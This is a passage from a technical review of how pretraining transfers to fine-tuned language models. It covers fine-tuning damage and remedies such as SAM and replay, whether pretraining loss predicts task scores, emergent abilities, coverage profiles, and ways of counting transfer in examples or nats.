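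Pretraining on classification alone worked best for recognising top quarks when labelled examples were plentiful and the network was large enough. When labelled examples were few, adding the missing-particle task helped most. Pretraining on generation did little for classification, and networks became significantly better at generating jets only if their pretraining had included generation. A single transfer score for "pretraining on jets" would hide these differences.

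The researchers tuned most training settings separately for each network size and combination of tasks to get the best fine-tuned results, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation than in the ossification experiment. However, at the two smaller sizes, every combination with the missing-particle task used a different optimiser from the rest, so some of that task's apparent advantage could come from the optimiser.

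### How much the remedies help

Developers can reduce the damage fine-tuning does to a model by changing how they pretrain it. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the update there and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm. Watts and colleagues pretrained a 60-million-parameter model with SAM on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on code. Its loss on general text rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a conventionally trained model with the same fine-tuning loss. Raising the peak learning rate and shortening its final decay also reduced the damage, even where these changes made the model slightly worse before fine-tuning.

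SAM roughly doubles the compute needed for each step, so the researchers also tried it for only the last 50 billion tokens of training an existing 1-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 42.9 on a set of standard tests, compared with 43.2 with the usual method. After fine-tuning, it lost 22% to 35% less performance than the usual model on three of four datasets, two for maths and one for following instructions. SAM brought no improvement on the fourth, a music dataset.

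When the pretrained model already exists, fine-tuning it at a lower learning rate can help. Rofin and colleagues tested four models with about 1 billion parameters and found that, at the same loss on the fine-tuning data, models trained at lower rates kept more of their general abilities. Because they compared models at equal loss, they don't say which rate best balances learning the new task with keeping old abilities.

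Another remedy is replay, which mixes general data back into fine-tuning. Researchers normally use it to protect old abilities, but *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* found that it also improved performance on the target task. The table shows how many times as much target data training without replay would need to reach the same loss.

| Target data | Replay in standard fine-tuning | Replay with one learning-rate schedule | Replay, with some target data used earlier |
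|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Instruction-following | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |

The last two columns use a stronger comparison method, in which pretraining and fine-tuning share one learning-rate schedule. (The paper's opening figure credits mathematics with the gains of 1.87 and 2.06, but its own later calculations agree with the values above.)

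The last column also measures the benefit of matching pretraining data to the target. Moving some of the limited target data into pretraining raised the gain for instruction-following from 2.06 to 4.80, but did not raise it for code. Replay and this early exposure to target data partly substitute for each other. When three-quarters of the target data was already in pretraining, more replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm.

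In the translation study, replacing the English pretraining text with an even mix of English and French improved efficiency and also removed the decline in BLEU. French alone worked almost as well. Isik and colleagues recommend fine-tuning several checkpoints during pretraining and measuring performance on the task itself. If the scores stop following a rising curve, they advise comparing the best checkpoint with a model trained from scratch before using more of the same data.

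Replay also helped an existing model with 8 billion parameters. Adding general instruction data raised accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5%, and adding general web text raised accuracy on questions in Basque by up to 2%. Replay requires extra computation because if half of the fine-tuning data is replay, training takes twice as many steps to cover the same target data.

### The weights or the recipe?

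Changing the fine-tuning recipe while keeping the same pretrained weights is the most direct way to find the source of a failure. In the replay experiments with the 8-billion-parameter model, the same weights gave better results on the target with a different mix of data, so at least part of the shortfall came from the recipe. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* suggests unstable first steps and overfitting to a small dataset as possible causes.

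The falling probe scores in chemistry are due to the pretrained weights, because training a linear probe doesn't change those weights. Useful knowledge may have remained in a form that a linear predictor couldn't use, so the scores don't prove that it had disappeared. Full fine-tuning recovered much of the performance.

In the translation study, changing only the pretraining text removed the decline, which suggests that the pretrained weights caused it. But Isik and colleagues tried only five fine-tuning learning rates, so a different fine-tuning setup might have produced better results from the English-only models.

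In overtraining, damage is roughly proportional to the sharpness of the weights times the squared distance that fine-tuning moves them. Because damage depends on both factors, a sharp model can tolerate gentle fine-tuning, while a flatter one can tolerate larger changes. Learning-rate decay lowers the pretraining loss but makes the weights sharper. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* recommends that developers release checkpoints from before the decay, which would let others start fine-tuning from less sharp weights.

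Nobody has run the corresponding test for ossification in these studies. It would involve fine-tuning the same small pretrained networks on a large amount of Python with many learning rates and schedules, and tuning the baselines equally well. If the pretrained networks then caught up with the baselines, the negative D_T in the 2021 experiment would be due to the training recipe.

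## Does a lower pretraining loss mean better behaviour on a given task?

Among models of very different sizes trained on the same data, a lower pretraining loss usually goes with better scores on tasks. It predicts better scores much less reliably among models of the same size trained in different ways. In the largest such comparison described here, the model with the lower loss did worse after fine-tuning about two times out of three.

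### One curve for models of every size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extrapolating from the scores of smaller models doesn't predict such an ability. But size is an imperfect measure of how much a model has learned. LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, because it had trained on more and better-filtered text.

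Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted task scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same corpus, tokenizer and architecture. They tested the models on 12 datasets by prompting them, without fine-tuning.

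On each dataset, models of all sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss. Models of different sizes with a loss near 2.0 did equally well on trivia questions, although the smaller ones needed more training to reach that loss. On eight of the datasets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell, with rank correlations between −0.947 and −0.996. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in both languages), the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores began to climb.

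Du and colleagues express this as a function with a threshold η:

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the pretraining loss, a score of 0 means chance performance, and f rises as L falls. The paper redefines an emergent ability as one that is present in models with lower pretraining loss but absent in models with higher loss. Under this definition, a small model can cross the threshold if it trains on enough data. But a developer whose models all have losses above 2.2 still can't tell from their MMLU scores that performance will improve at lower losses.

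The value 2.2 holds only for this tokenizer and corpus. A tokenizer that cuts text into smaller pieces would give a lower loss per token without a change in ability. The evidence from other models is weaker. The researchers took the losses and scores of four LLaMA models from published plots, and most points again fell on one curve. But early in training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. The researchers suspect that smoothing in the original plots caused this, but they could not check.

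In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use the term "perplexity-capability correspondence" for the general pattern that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities. According to them, Mayilvahanan and co-authors showed in 2025 that this pattern holds across different model sizes, training settings, architectures and even tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

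### From one loss to another

The condition on data matters because a good model of one kind of text can be a poor model of another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, measured how improvement carries over between six datasets, some with no code and one made up entirely of it. They trained 88 models on each, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and tested them on the other datasets without fine-tuning. The losses followed

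L₁ ≈ K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁|₀

where L₀ is a model's loss on the source dataset, E₀ the lowest loss possible there, and L₁ the same model's loss on the target. E₁|₀ is the target loss that would remain after unlimited training on the source. K and κ are fitted constants.

The exponent κ determines whether equal reductions in source loss help the target less or more as the source loss falls. Suppose κ is 2 and the source loss is 1 nat above its floor. Reducing it by half a nat removes three-quarters of the target's excess loss, and the next half-nat removes the remaining quarter. Models trained on ordinary web text showed similar diminishing returns when tested on code. On several sets of multiple-choice questions, κ was below 1, so later improvements helped more than earlier ones. The researchers suggest that such questions resemble rare parts of the pretraining data, which a model learns only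 late in training or when it is large.

E₁|₀ resembles the transfer gap in Barnett's fitted law, except that the model never trains on the target. E₁|₀ was often well above the loss a model could reach by training directly on the target, even when the source and target were similar mixes of text.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but were trained on different datasets. One model's training loss predicted the other's through a law of the same form, with κ between 0.88 and 1.13. The fits extrapolated well to models with 3.3 billion parameters that used 20 times as much computation. K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72, so the same computation lowered the loss by quite different amounts on different datasets. Two models that each reach a loss of 2.5 on different datasets therefore may not have learned equally much.

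### A predictable average of unpredictable tasks

Developers usually compare models by task scores and want to forecast them before an expensive training run. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web datasets. For each training dataset, they fitted the average error on a group of tasks as

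error = ε − k · e^(−γL)

where L is the loss on a fixed set of web text and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. From runs that took a twentieth of the computation, they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point.

The average covered 17 of the 46 available tasks. Gadre and colleagues kept a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance on it by 10 points. This is a reasonable way to choose tasks with a measurable signal, but it excludes any task on which small models perform no better than chance, as all models did on MMLU when their loss was above 2.2. They acknowledge that errors on individual tasks can be hard to predict.

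In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined the same models on all 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend. The two papers' results are consistent because averaging over selected tasks cancels much of the irregularity, so the average can be predictable when many of the individual tasks are not.

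The 39% figure depends on the range of losses as well as on the tasks. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' models but not in another collection, where the models' losses were too similar. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might likewise become regular in models with a lower loss than any in the study. CommonsenseQA results rose and then fell in Gadre and colleagues' models but improved smoothly in the other collection. The two teams used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

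The relationship between loss and task performance can also depend on the text used to measure the loss. Models trained on different datasets have to be compared on the same text, and Lourie and colleagues (2025) tried two: C4, a web dataset, and a collection of code in 100 programming languages. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied dataset. On HellaSwag, a task that asks for the likeliest continuation of a description, both groups followed the same curve of performance against loss when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on code, the models trained on C4 appeared far better at any given loss. This is probably because C4 excludes most code, so a model trained on it can be good at English and still have a high loss on programs. On CoQA, which consists of questions asked in conversation, changing the test text reversed which training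 dataset looked better.

| Work | Model sizes | Held fixed within each fit | What the loss predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 300 million to 32 billion | Corpus, tokenizer, architecture | Scores on 12 datasets, four of them only below a threshold |
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues | 20 million to 3.3 billion | Source dataset, architecture, training method | Loss on other text and on correct answers |
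| Gadre and colleagues | 11 million to 6.9 billion | Training dataset, test text | Average error on 17 selected tasks |

None of these experiments included fine-tuning.

### How a smooth gain becomes a jump

Part of the irregularity comes from how a test turns probabilities into a score. The probability that a model gives to a complete answer is e^(−total loss on that answer). If an answer has 20 tokens with the same loss on each, the chance of producing all of them correctly is e^(−20 × loss per token).

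The table applies this to a made-up test with 500 questions, each with a 20-token correct answer. The model samples one answer per question, which is marked correct only if it matches exactly.

| Loss per token (nats) | Chance of getting one token right | Chance of an exact match | Expected score out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 61% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 0.30 | 74% | 0.25% | 1 |
| 0.20 | 82% | 1.8% | 9 |
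| 0.10 | 90% | 14% | 68 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 37% | 184 |
| 0.02 | 98% | 67% | 335 |

Lowering the loss from 0.3 to 0.2 adds about 8 correct answers, and lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds nearly 60. The logarithm of the exact-match rate rises linearly as the loss falls, and a score that gave credit for each correct token would show steady progress. But someone who saw only the exact-match scores might think the model had suddenly acquired the skill at a loss of about 0.2.

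Schaeffer and co-authors argued in 2023 that emergent abilities arise from metrics that are discontinuous or far from linear. Du and colleagues tested this idea on MMLU and the Chinese exam by replacing accuracy with the model's probability for the correct option. This probability varies continuously, but it too stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The choice of metric can create a jump, but it doesn't explain every threshold.

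They also calculated the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. It did improve before the threshold. However, a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. If it puts all its probability on one of four options at random, it averages 1.5. If it gives each option 25%, it scores

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

In both cases the model picks the right answer a quarter of the time. Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75, the score for giving every answer equal probability, so the models had at most become less overconfident.

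Multiple-choice accuracy depends on the wrong options as much as on the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a biology question a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01. With more pretraining, it learns more of the vocabulary of biology, and the probabilities rise to 0.04 and 0.05. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 3.9 nats to 3.2, but the model now chooses the wrong answer. Predicting accuracy also requires knowing how the probability of each wrong option changes, and a loss measured on correct text doesn't contain that information.

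This may explain why Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that performance on MMLU improved smoothly, with no sign of emergence, whereas Du and colleagues found a threshold. Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer, written as the completion of a sentence. That loss can fall because a model has become better at predicting the language of a subject, which also makes the wrong answers more probable. Their smooth curve helps forecast this loss, but it doesn't establish that the model is getting better at choosing the correct answer.

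Two models can also have nearly the same pretraining loss but differ substantially on a rare kind of text, because the loss is a mean over every token in a huge and varied collection. If one token in 10,000 comes from text that resembles exam questions, improving the prediction of that text by a full nat lowers the overall loss by only 0.0001, far too little to notice on a training curve. When only the size of the model or the length of training varies, models seem to learn the various kinds of text in much the same order, which would explain why the average loss is a guide to so many tasks. A change in the data or the training method can change that order.

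### Equal loss, unequal transfer

Models with the same pretraining loss can also perform differently after fine-tuning. According to Du and colleagues, Liu and co-authors studied such cases in 2022 and attributed the differences to model size and the training algorithm. Liu and co-authors' theory concerns models close to the lowest possible pretraining loss, where many different settings of the weights give about the same loss. Some of these settings are better starting points for fine-tuning than others. The architecture and the training algorithm affect which settings training is likely to reach, an effect researchers call implicit bias.

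Du and colleagues doubted that this theory applied to large language models, which in 2024 were still far from the limit. But they also cited Tay and co-authors, who found that ordinary transformers and Switch Transformers with the same pretraining loss had different results after fine-tuning. Switch Transformers send each token through only part of the network.

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested how well pretraining loss ranks models of the same size. They trained 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model, each on 100 billion tokens. Thirty-five of the variants combined seven training objectives with five learning rates. The objectives included ordinary next-token prediction and span corruption, in which the model restores missing stretches of text. The other 15 changed the mix of data, kept only documents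 of certain lengths or labelled the text with its source.

They fine-tuned all 50 models on three kinds of task: commonsense reasoning, answering questions using retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 pairs of models, they tested whether a measurement made before fine-tuning predicted which model did better afterwards.

| Measurement before fine-tuning | Commonsense | With documents | From memory |
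|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing spans | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Prompted score on questions with documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Classifier that combines five measurements | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so perplexity was worse than useless for anyone who trusted it. The best single measurement was the model's score when it answered questions from documents after seeing five examples in its prompt. It was the best or nearly the best predictor even for the other two kinds of task. The classifier learned from pairs among 30 of the models and made predictions about pairs among the other 20. (Its row gives the average over 20 random divisions of the models.)

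In the same tests on 20 models, the classifier had an error rate of 25% on commonsense tasks, compared with 69% for ordinary perplexity. The researchers base their claim to have cut the error by more than half on this comparison. The gain is smaller when the classifier is compared with a rule that always picks the model with the worse perplexity. That rule would have been wrong 31% of the time on commonsense tasks, 37% with documents and 33% from memory, and the classifier removed only a fifth to a quarter of those errors. Perplexity contained a lot of information about these models, but in the opposite direction from what developers would expect. Developers would have had to fine-tune some of the models before they could rely on the reversed rule.

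The classifier was right about 90% of the time for the fifth of pairs with the largest differences in fine-tuned scores, where a correct prediction matters most. It was barely better than chance for the fifth with the most similar scores. The seven or eight models it ranked highest always included the best one, so it could save a developer some fine-tuning runs, though not all. The results may not extend to other kinds of variant, because the classifier's training and test models came from the same small set of designs. Zeng and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

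### Why perplexity pointed the wrong way

The choice of pretraining objective partly explains why perplexity failed to predict fine-tuned scores. A model trained only on span corruption isn't trained on ordinary next-token prediction, so its perplexity is poor, but span corruption prepared models well for fine-tuning on these tasks. The model with the worst perplexity of the 50 was trained this way, and its fine-tuned commonsense score of about 75 was at the top of the range. The three models tied for the best perplexity scored about 70.

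Learning rate had a separate effect. The table lists the five models that were trained on span corruption with the same data and differed only in learning rate. Zeng and colleagues published inverse perplexities, which are converted to perplexities here.

| Learning rate | Perplexity | Commonsense score when prompted | Commonsense score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 2.60 | 60.3 | 70.3 |
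| 0.0001 | 2.65 | 59.8 | 73.6 |
| 0.0005 | 2.78 | 58.4 | 74.6 |
| 0.00075 | 3.02 | 56.9 | 75.2 |
| 0.001 | 3.27 | 56.5 | 75.4 |

The five models rank in the same order by prompted score as by perplexity, and in the reverse order after fine-tuning. Lower loss therefore meant better behaviour in these models only before fine-tuning. The perplexity-capability correspondence may hold for models used as they are and fail for the same models after fine-tuning, which would reconcile it with Zeng and colleagues' result.

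The pattern is clearest in this group. With most of the other objectives, higher learning rates also gave worse perplexity and better fine-tuned scores, but the prompted scores often hardly changed. The paper doesn't explain the effect. One possible explanation is sharpness, since a higher peak learning rate also made Watts and colleagues' models less fragile during fine-tuning. The overtrained OLMo-1B checkpoints also rank differently before and after fine-tuning.

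### When fine-tuning erases the differences

Models with very different pretraining losses can also score almost the same after fine-tuning. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 small transformers, each with 16 million parameters. Of these, 26 were trained by federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, and one was trained conventionally on all the data together. Perplexity on held-out pretraining text ranged from 89 for the conventional model to 384 for the worst federated one.

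The researchers then fine-tuned every model on GLUE, a set of English language-understanding tests. All the scores were between 50.0 and 53.1. The conventional model scored 51.9, lower than most of the federated models. When the researchers fine-tuned five selected models on only 0.1% of the data, the scores ranged more widely, from 30.5 to 37.3, but still didn't follow the order of the models' perplexities.

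Großer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on such tests is an unreliable way to judge pretraining, but their control experiment points to a narrower conclusion. Five networks with random weights and no pretraining scored between 50.9 and 52.6 after the same fine-tuning. Pretraining these tiny models therefore had almost no benefit on GLUE, and a test that can't be used to distinguish pretrained networks from untrained ones can't be used to rank the pretrained ones either. The result is a reason for caution about small experiments, but it is weak evidence about models large enough to benefit from pretraining.

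When the researchers froze each network and trained only a final layer on top, the correlation between perplexity and GLUE score was 0.42, which they describe as the closest agreement among the fine-tuning methods. But lower perplexity is better, while higher GLUE scores are better, so a positive correlation means that the models with worse perplexity tended to score higher. With full fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.28, which has the expected sign. Without any fine-tuning, perplexity on the text of the GLUE tests had a correlation of 0.83 with perplexity on the pretraining text. One loss therefore predicted another, as in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments, even though neither predicted the task scores.

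### Loss is a mean, coverage is a tail

Developers often continue with reinforcement learning after pretraining, or have a model make many attempts and keep the best. Both methods need the model to produce a good response at least occasionally. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that the loss can miss this property and propose a measure that captures it, the coverage profile:

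Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a complete response drawn from the data, π(y | x) is its true probability in the data and π̂(y | x) is its probability under the model. Cov_N is the share of the data's responses whose probability under the model is at most 1/N of their true probability. Despite the name, a lower value is better. If N is 100, the model produces each response counted in Cov_N at most a hundredth as often as it occurs in the data, so 100 attempts will probably not make up for the difference.

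Let X be the logarithm of the ratio π/π̂. The mean of X is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the reducible part of the model's loss. Cov_N is the probability that X is at least log N. A mean and a tail probability can rank two models differently, as this made-up example shows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of X | 2 for every response | 0 for 90% of responses, 15 for the other 10% |
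| KL divergence | 2.0 nats | 1.5 nats |
| Cov_N for N = 5 | 100% | 10% |
| Cov_N for N = 100 | 0% | 10% |

Model B has the lower loss and is the better choice for a single attempt. But it produces a tenth of the responses about 3 million times too rarely, so in practice they almost never appear. Model A produces every response about 7 times too rarely, which a hundred attempts can make up for. If the difficult problems need responses from the tenth that model B almost never produces, model A will do better with many attempts despite its higher loss.

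The KL divergence does limit how bad coverage can be. For N greater than e,

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

One proof of the bound uses the quantity X − 1 + e^(−X), which is never negative. The mean of e^(−X) over the data's responses is at most 1, because it is a sum of probabilities under the model. The mean of the quantity is therefore at most the mean of X, which is the KL divergence. Whenever X is at least log N, the quantity is at least log N − 1, which equals log(N/e). So the KL divergence is at least Cov_N times log(N/e), and dividing by log(N/e) gives the bound.

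With a KL divergence of 2 nats and N = 1,000, the bound guarantees that Cov_N is at most 34%. For long responses, the bound is usually uninformative, because the divergence is measured over the complete response and adds up across its tokens. An excess loss of only 0.05 nats per token adds up to 25 nats over 500 tokens. With 1,000 attempts, the bound is then above 4, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 10% would take about 10¹⁰⁹ attempts.

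Coverage can be good even when the bound is useless. Suppose the right answer to some prompt is "no" 99% of the time and "yes" 1% of the time, and a model learns from 50 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of them is a "yes", and the best fit to the examples then gives "yes" a probability of zero. This makes the KL divergence infinite, but Cov_N is only 1%, however large N is. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that next-token prediction can reach good coverage from less data than it needs for a low cross-entropy, and that the advantage grows with N.

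They also trained models on a synthetic reasoning task about graphs. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For small N, the two measures were about equally good at predicting the share of problems that a checkpoint solved in at least one of N attempts. For large N, coverage was the better predictor. A procedure that compared checkpoints in a tournament chose one that was better at solving problems in many attempts than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence. In another experiment, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the responses, while coverage did not change with length.

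These results are hard to apply to ordinary language models because calculating the coverage profile requires the true probability of each response in the data, which nobody knows for natural text. One exception is a model trained to imitate another model, since the imitated model's probabilities are available. Chen and colleagues suggest substitutes for the coverage profile when choosing between checkpoints, but their direct evidence that coverage predicts performance comes from the graph task.

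The theory also assumes that the pretraining data contains good responses to the task. If the data's responses are right 10% of the time, the shortfall after N attempts can be ten times Cov_N/10, so small failures of coverage do more harm when the data is weak. Choosing the best attempt also requires a reliable way to recognise success, which exists for many mathematics problems but not for a tendency such as flattery.

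The link to reinforcement learning is mostly empirical. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a model's success over many attempts strongly indicated how well it would do after reinforcement learning. They say the theory behind this link is less well understood than the theory of repeated attempts. If a task has checkable answers, a developer can at least measure success over N attempts without knowing the coverage profile.

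### What equal loss means for effective data

Effective data transferred, D_T, depends entirely on matching losses. A fine-tuned network and the from-scratch network that matches it predict Python equally well, but they may not write equally good programs. The evidence that equal loss brings equal ability comes from models that shared their pretraining data, while these two networks learned from different data by design. For instance, the pretrained network may be better at following the English comments in a program and the from-scratch network at using Python's libraries, even though their average loss is the same.

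The loss on the target is still a better basis for such a measure than the loss on general text. It avoids the arbitrary choice of test text that reversed Lourie and colleagues' comparison of C4 and RedPajama. It is also measured after fine-tuning, whereas the measurements that failed in Zeng and colleagues' experiment were taken before it. But the same amount of effective data can change a task score by different amounts. In the exact-match example, effective data that lowers the loss by 0.1 nats per token could add 8 correct answers or 60, depending on the starting point.

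Measurements on small networks are also risky because the losses of these networks depend heavily on training settings. When Lourie and colleagues (2026) chose settings at random, only 7.9% of them got a network with 4 million parameters within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Fitting a scaling law to networks with 4 million to 34 million parameters failed when they tried only 4 or 16 settings per size, but became accurate with 256. It is therefore easy to undertune a small from-scratch baseline, and undertuning it inflates D_T.

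Two networks with the same loss on the same target data have the same KL divergence from it, but their coverage can differ. Equal effective data therefore does not guarantee that they will perform equally well with repeated attempts or after reinforcement learning. A developer who plans to use either method would learn more by counting how many of the same problems each network solves in N attempts, or by training both equally on the task before testing them.

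## How can transfer be measured for a behaviour rather than a loss?

Effective data transferred compares two networks at the same loss. To measure transfer to a behaviour, we can compare them at the same task score instead. We pick a score s, such as 80% of questions answered correctly, and find the smallest number of target examples with which each network reaches it. If the from-scratch baseline needs n₀(s) examples and the pretrained network needs n₁(s), pretraining was worth

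n₀(s) − n₁(s)

examples, and it stretched the target data by a factor of n₀(s) / n₁(s).

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, define such a count formally and call it the ε sample complexity:

min { n : L(A, n) ≤ ε }

Here L(A, n) is the average loss that a training procedure A reaches with n examples, and ε is the highest loss that still counts as solving the task. The definition also works for accuracy, as long as more data never lowers it.

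One test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A small classifier that read the features of a network pretrained on photographs needed 3,395 digits to reach a loss of 0.1. A classifier that read the raw pixels needed 31,936, so using the features saved about 28,500 examples, a 9.4-fold reduction. The larger count is approximate because 31,936 was the size of the largest dataset, and the classifier may have reached that loss somewhere between the two largest dataset sizes. The comparison also changes more than the pretraining, so a network of the same design with random weights would have been a closer baseline than raw pixels.

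### When the baseline never reaches the score

Whitney and colleagues also tested features from a network trained to compress the digits. The classifier that used them never reached a loss of 0.1, so they could report only that it would need more than 31,936 examples.

This is the usual situation for language models. A network trained from scratch on mathematics problems may score close to zero with either 1,000 or 8,000 problems. Then n₀(s) has no measured value, so neither the difference nor the ratio can be calculated. We can't tell from the experiment whether a million problems would be enough or no number would. A smaller problem is that the ratio is infinite when a pretrained network reaches the score without any examples, although the difference is still meaningful.

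One solution is to use a weaker pretrained model as the reference. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) pretrained one network design on between 600 and 30,000 hours of electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity) and fine-tuned each version on the same tasks. Going from the smallest amount to the largest raised the average score by 6.69 percentage points when the training and test recordings came from the same people, and by 4.22 points when they came from different people. These gains measure the effect of the last 29,400 hours and exclude any effect of the first 600. Results from studies that use different references can't be compared directly.

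Another solution is to lower the threshold until the baseline can reach it. The count can then be computed, but it may measure a different skill. For example, on a test with four options per question, a network trained from scratch could reach 30% by learning which letter is most often correct.

The last option is to give up counting examples and report the gain in score at each data budget d:

G(d) = score after pretraining and fine-tuning on d − score after training from scratch on d

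This measure is always defined. Chen, Peng and colleagues calculated it for ten EEG models with 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the labelled data. The mean gain rose from 0.4 points with 2% of the data to 8.2 points with all of it, and every model gained when at least 25% of the data was used.

In the Python experiments, by contrast, pretraining lowered the loss most when target data was scarce. The EEG models may behave differently, but the scoring could also explain the result. With 2% of the labels, both networks may be close to guessing, so their scores would be similar even if one had learned more. Chen, Peng and colleagues also conclude that pretrained models can do better when labels are limited, but they base this on gains early in fine-tuning, which are evidence about short training rather than small datasets. For small datasets, their result is the 0.4-point difference.

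### What a prompt is worth

We can average over all the scores that both methods reach instead of choosing a single score. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, did this to compare two ways of fine-tuning the same 355-million-parameter pretrained model. In one, they added a generic output layer that picks a category. In the other, they wrote the task as a sentence with a blank, so the model answers a question about a passage by filling in "Yes" or "No". They trained on 10 examples, then on steadily larger sets up to the full dataset, with four runs at each size.

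Their measure is the area between the two learning curves divided by its height:

average advantage = [1 / (s₂ − s₁)] · ∫ (n_layer(s) − n_prompt(s)) ds, from s₁ to s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the lowest and highest scores at which the curves can be matched. The unit is training examples. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt was worth 3,506 examples, give or take 536. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was worth −424, so the prompt did harm. Replacing the generic layer with a from-scratch network and the prompt with a pretrained one would turn this into a measure of transfer.

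Le Scao and Rush also tested where the advantage comes from by replacing the answer words with random first names, which the model had to learn to use as labels. On MNLI, the prompt with random names was still worth 3,355 examples. On CB, a much smaller dataset, the advantage fell from 90 examples to 12. The meaning of the answer words therefore accounted for most of the advantage on CB but little of it on MNLI.

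Averaging doesn't help when a baseline fails to learn. On MultiRC, a reading test, the model with the generic layer never did better than always giving the most common answer, even though it was pretrained. Le Scao and Rush give a lower bound of 384 examples for this test, with an uncertainty of 378.

At each dataset size, they plotted the best score achieved with that many examples or fewer. The curve therefore never falls, so each score has a single crossing point, but this also hides any case in which more data made the model worse. They also weighted every point of accuracy equally. Giving more weight to gains near the top of the curve increased the prompt's advantage on MNLI and CB but reduced it on two other tests, BoolQ and COPA.

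### Counting nats instead of examples

Description length accounts for how much probability the network assigned to each label, whereas a count of examples treats every label the same. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a network and the same inputs, and the sender wants to transmit the labels. With the best code, the length of each encoded label in nats equals the network's loss on it. After each label, both sides train their copies on it in the same way, so later labels take fewer nats to send as the network learns.

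Whitney and colleagues' surplus description length adds up only the cost above the target loss:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(A, n) − ε), over n = 1, 2, 3, …

The sum stops growing once the network has solved the task. With a target loss of 0.1 on MNIST, it was 261 nats for the pretrained features and 1,837 for raw pixels. The pretrained features therefore reduced the sum by a factor of 7.0, while they reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 9.4. The factors differ because more of the pixel classifier's examples came when its loss was only slightly above the target, and those examples add little to the sum.

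Fixing the target loss in advance also prevents a choice based on too little data. With 60 digits, the features from the compression network gave the lowest loss of the three options, 0.70, so someone comparing the options at that size would have picked them. With 31,936 digits, they gave the highest loss, 0.13, and they were the only option that never reached the target.

Surplus description length still requires enough data to reach that target. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid this by subtracting the loss that the network actually achieves:

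EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i just before the network trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final loss on new data. Suppose the first-pass losses on 1,000 labels sum to 900 nats and the trained network has a test loss of 0.6 nats per label. The excess description length is then 900 − 1,000 × 0.6 = 300 nats. This is the amount of generally useful information the network has taken from the labels. Measuring it requires one fine-tuning run and a test set, but no from-scratch baseline.

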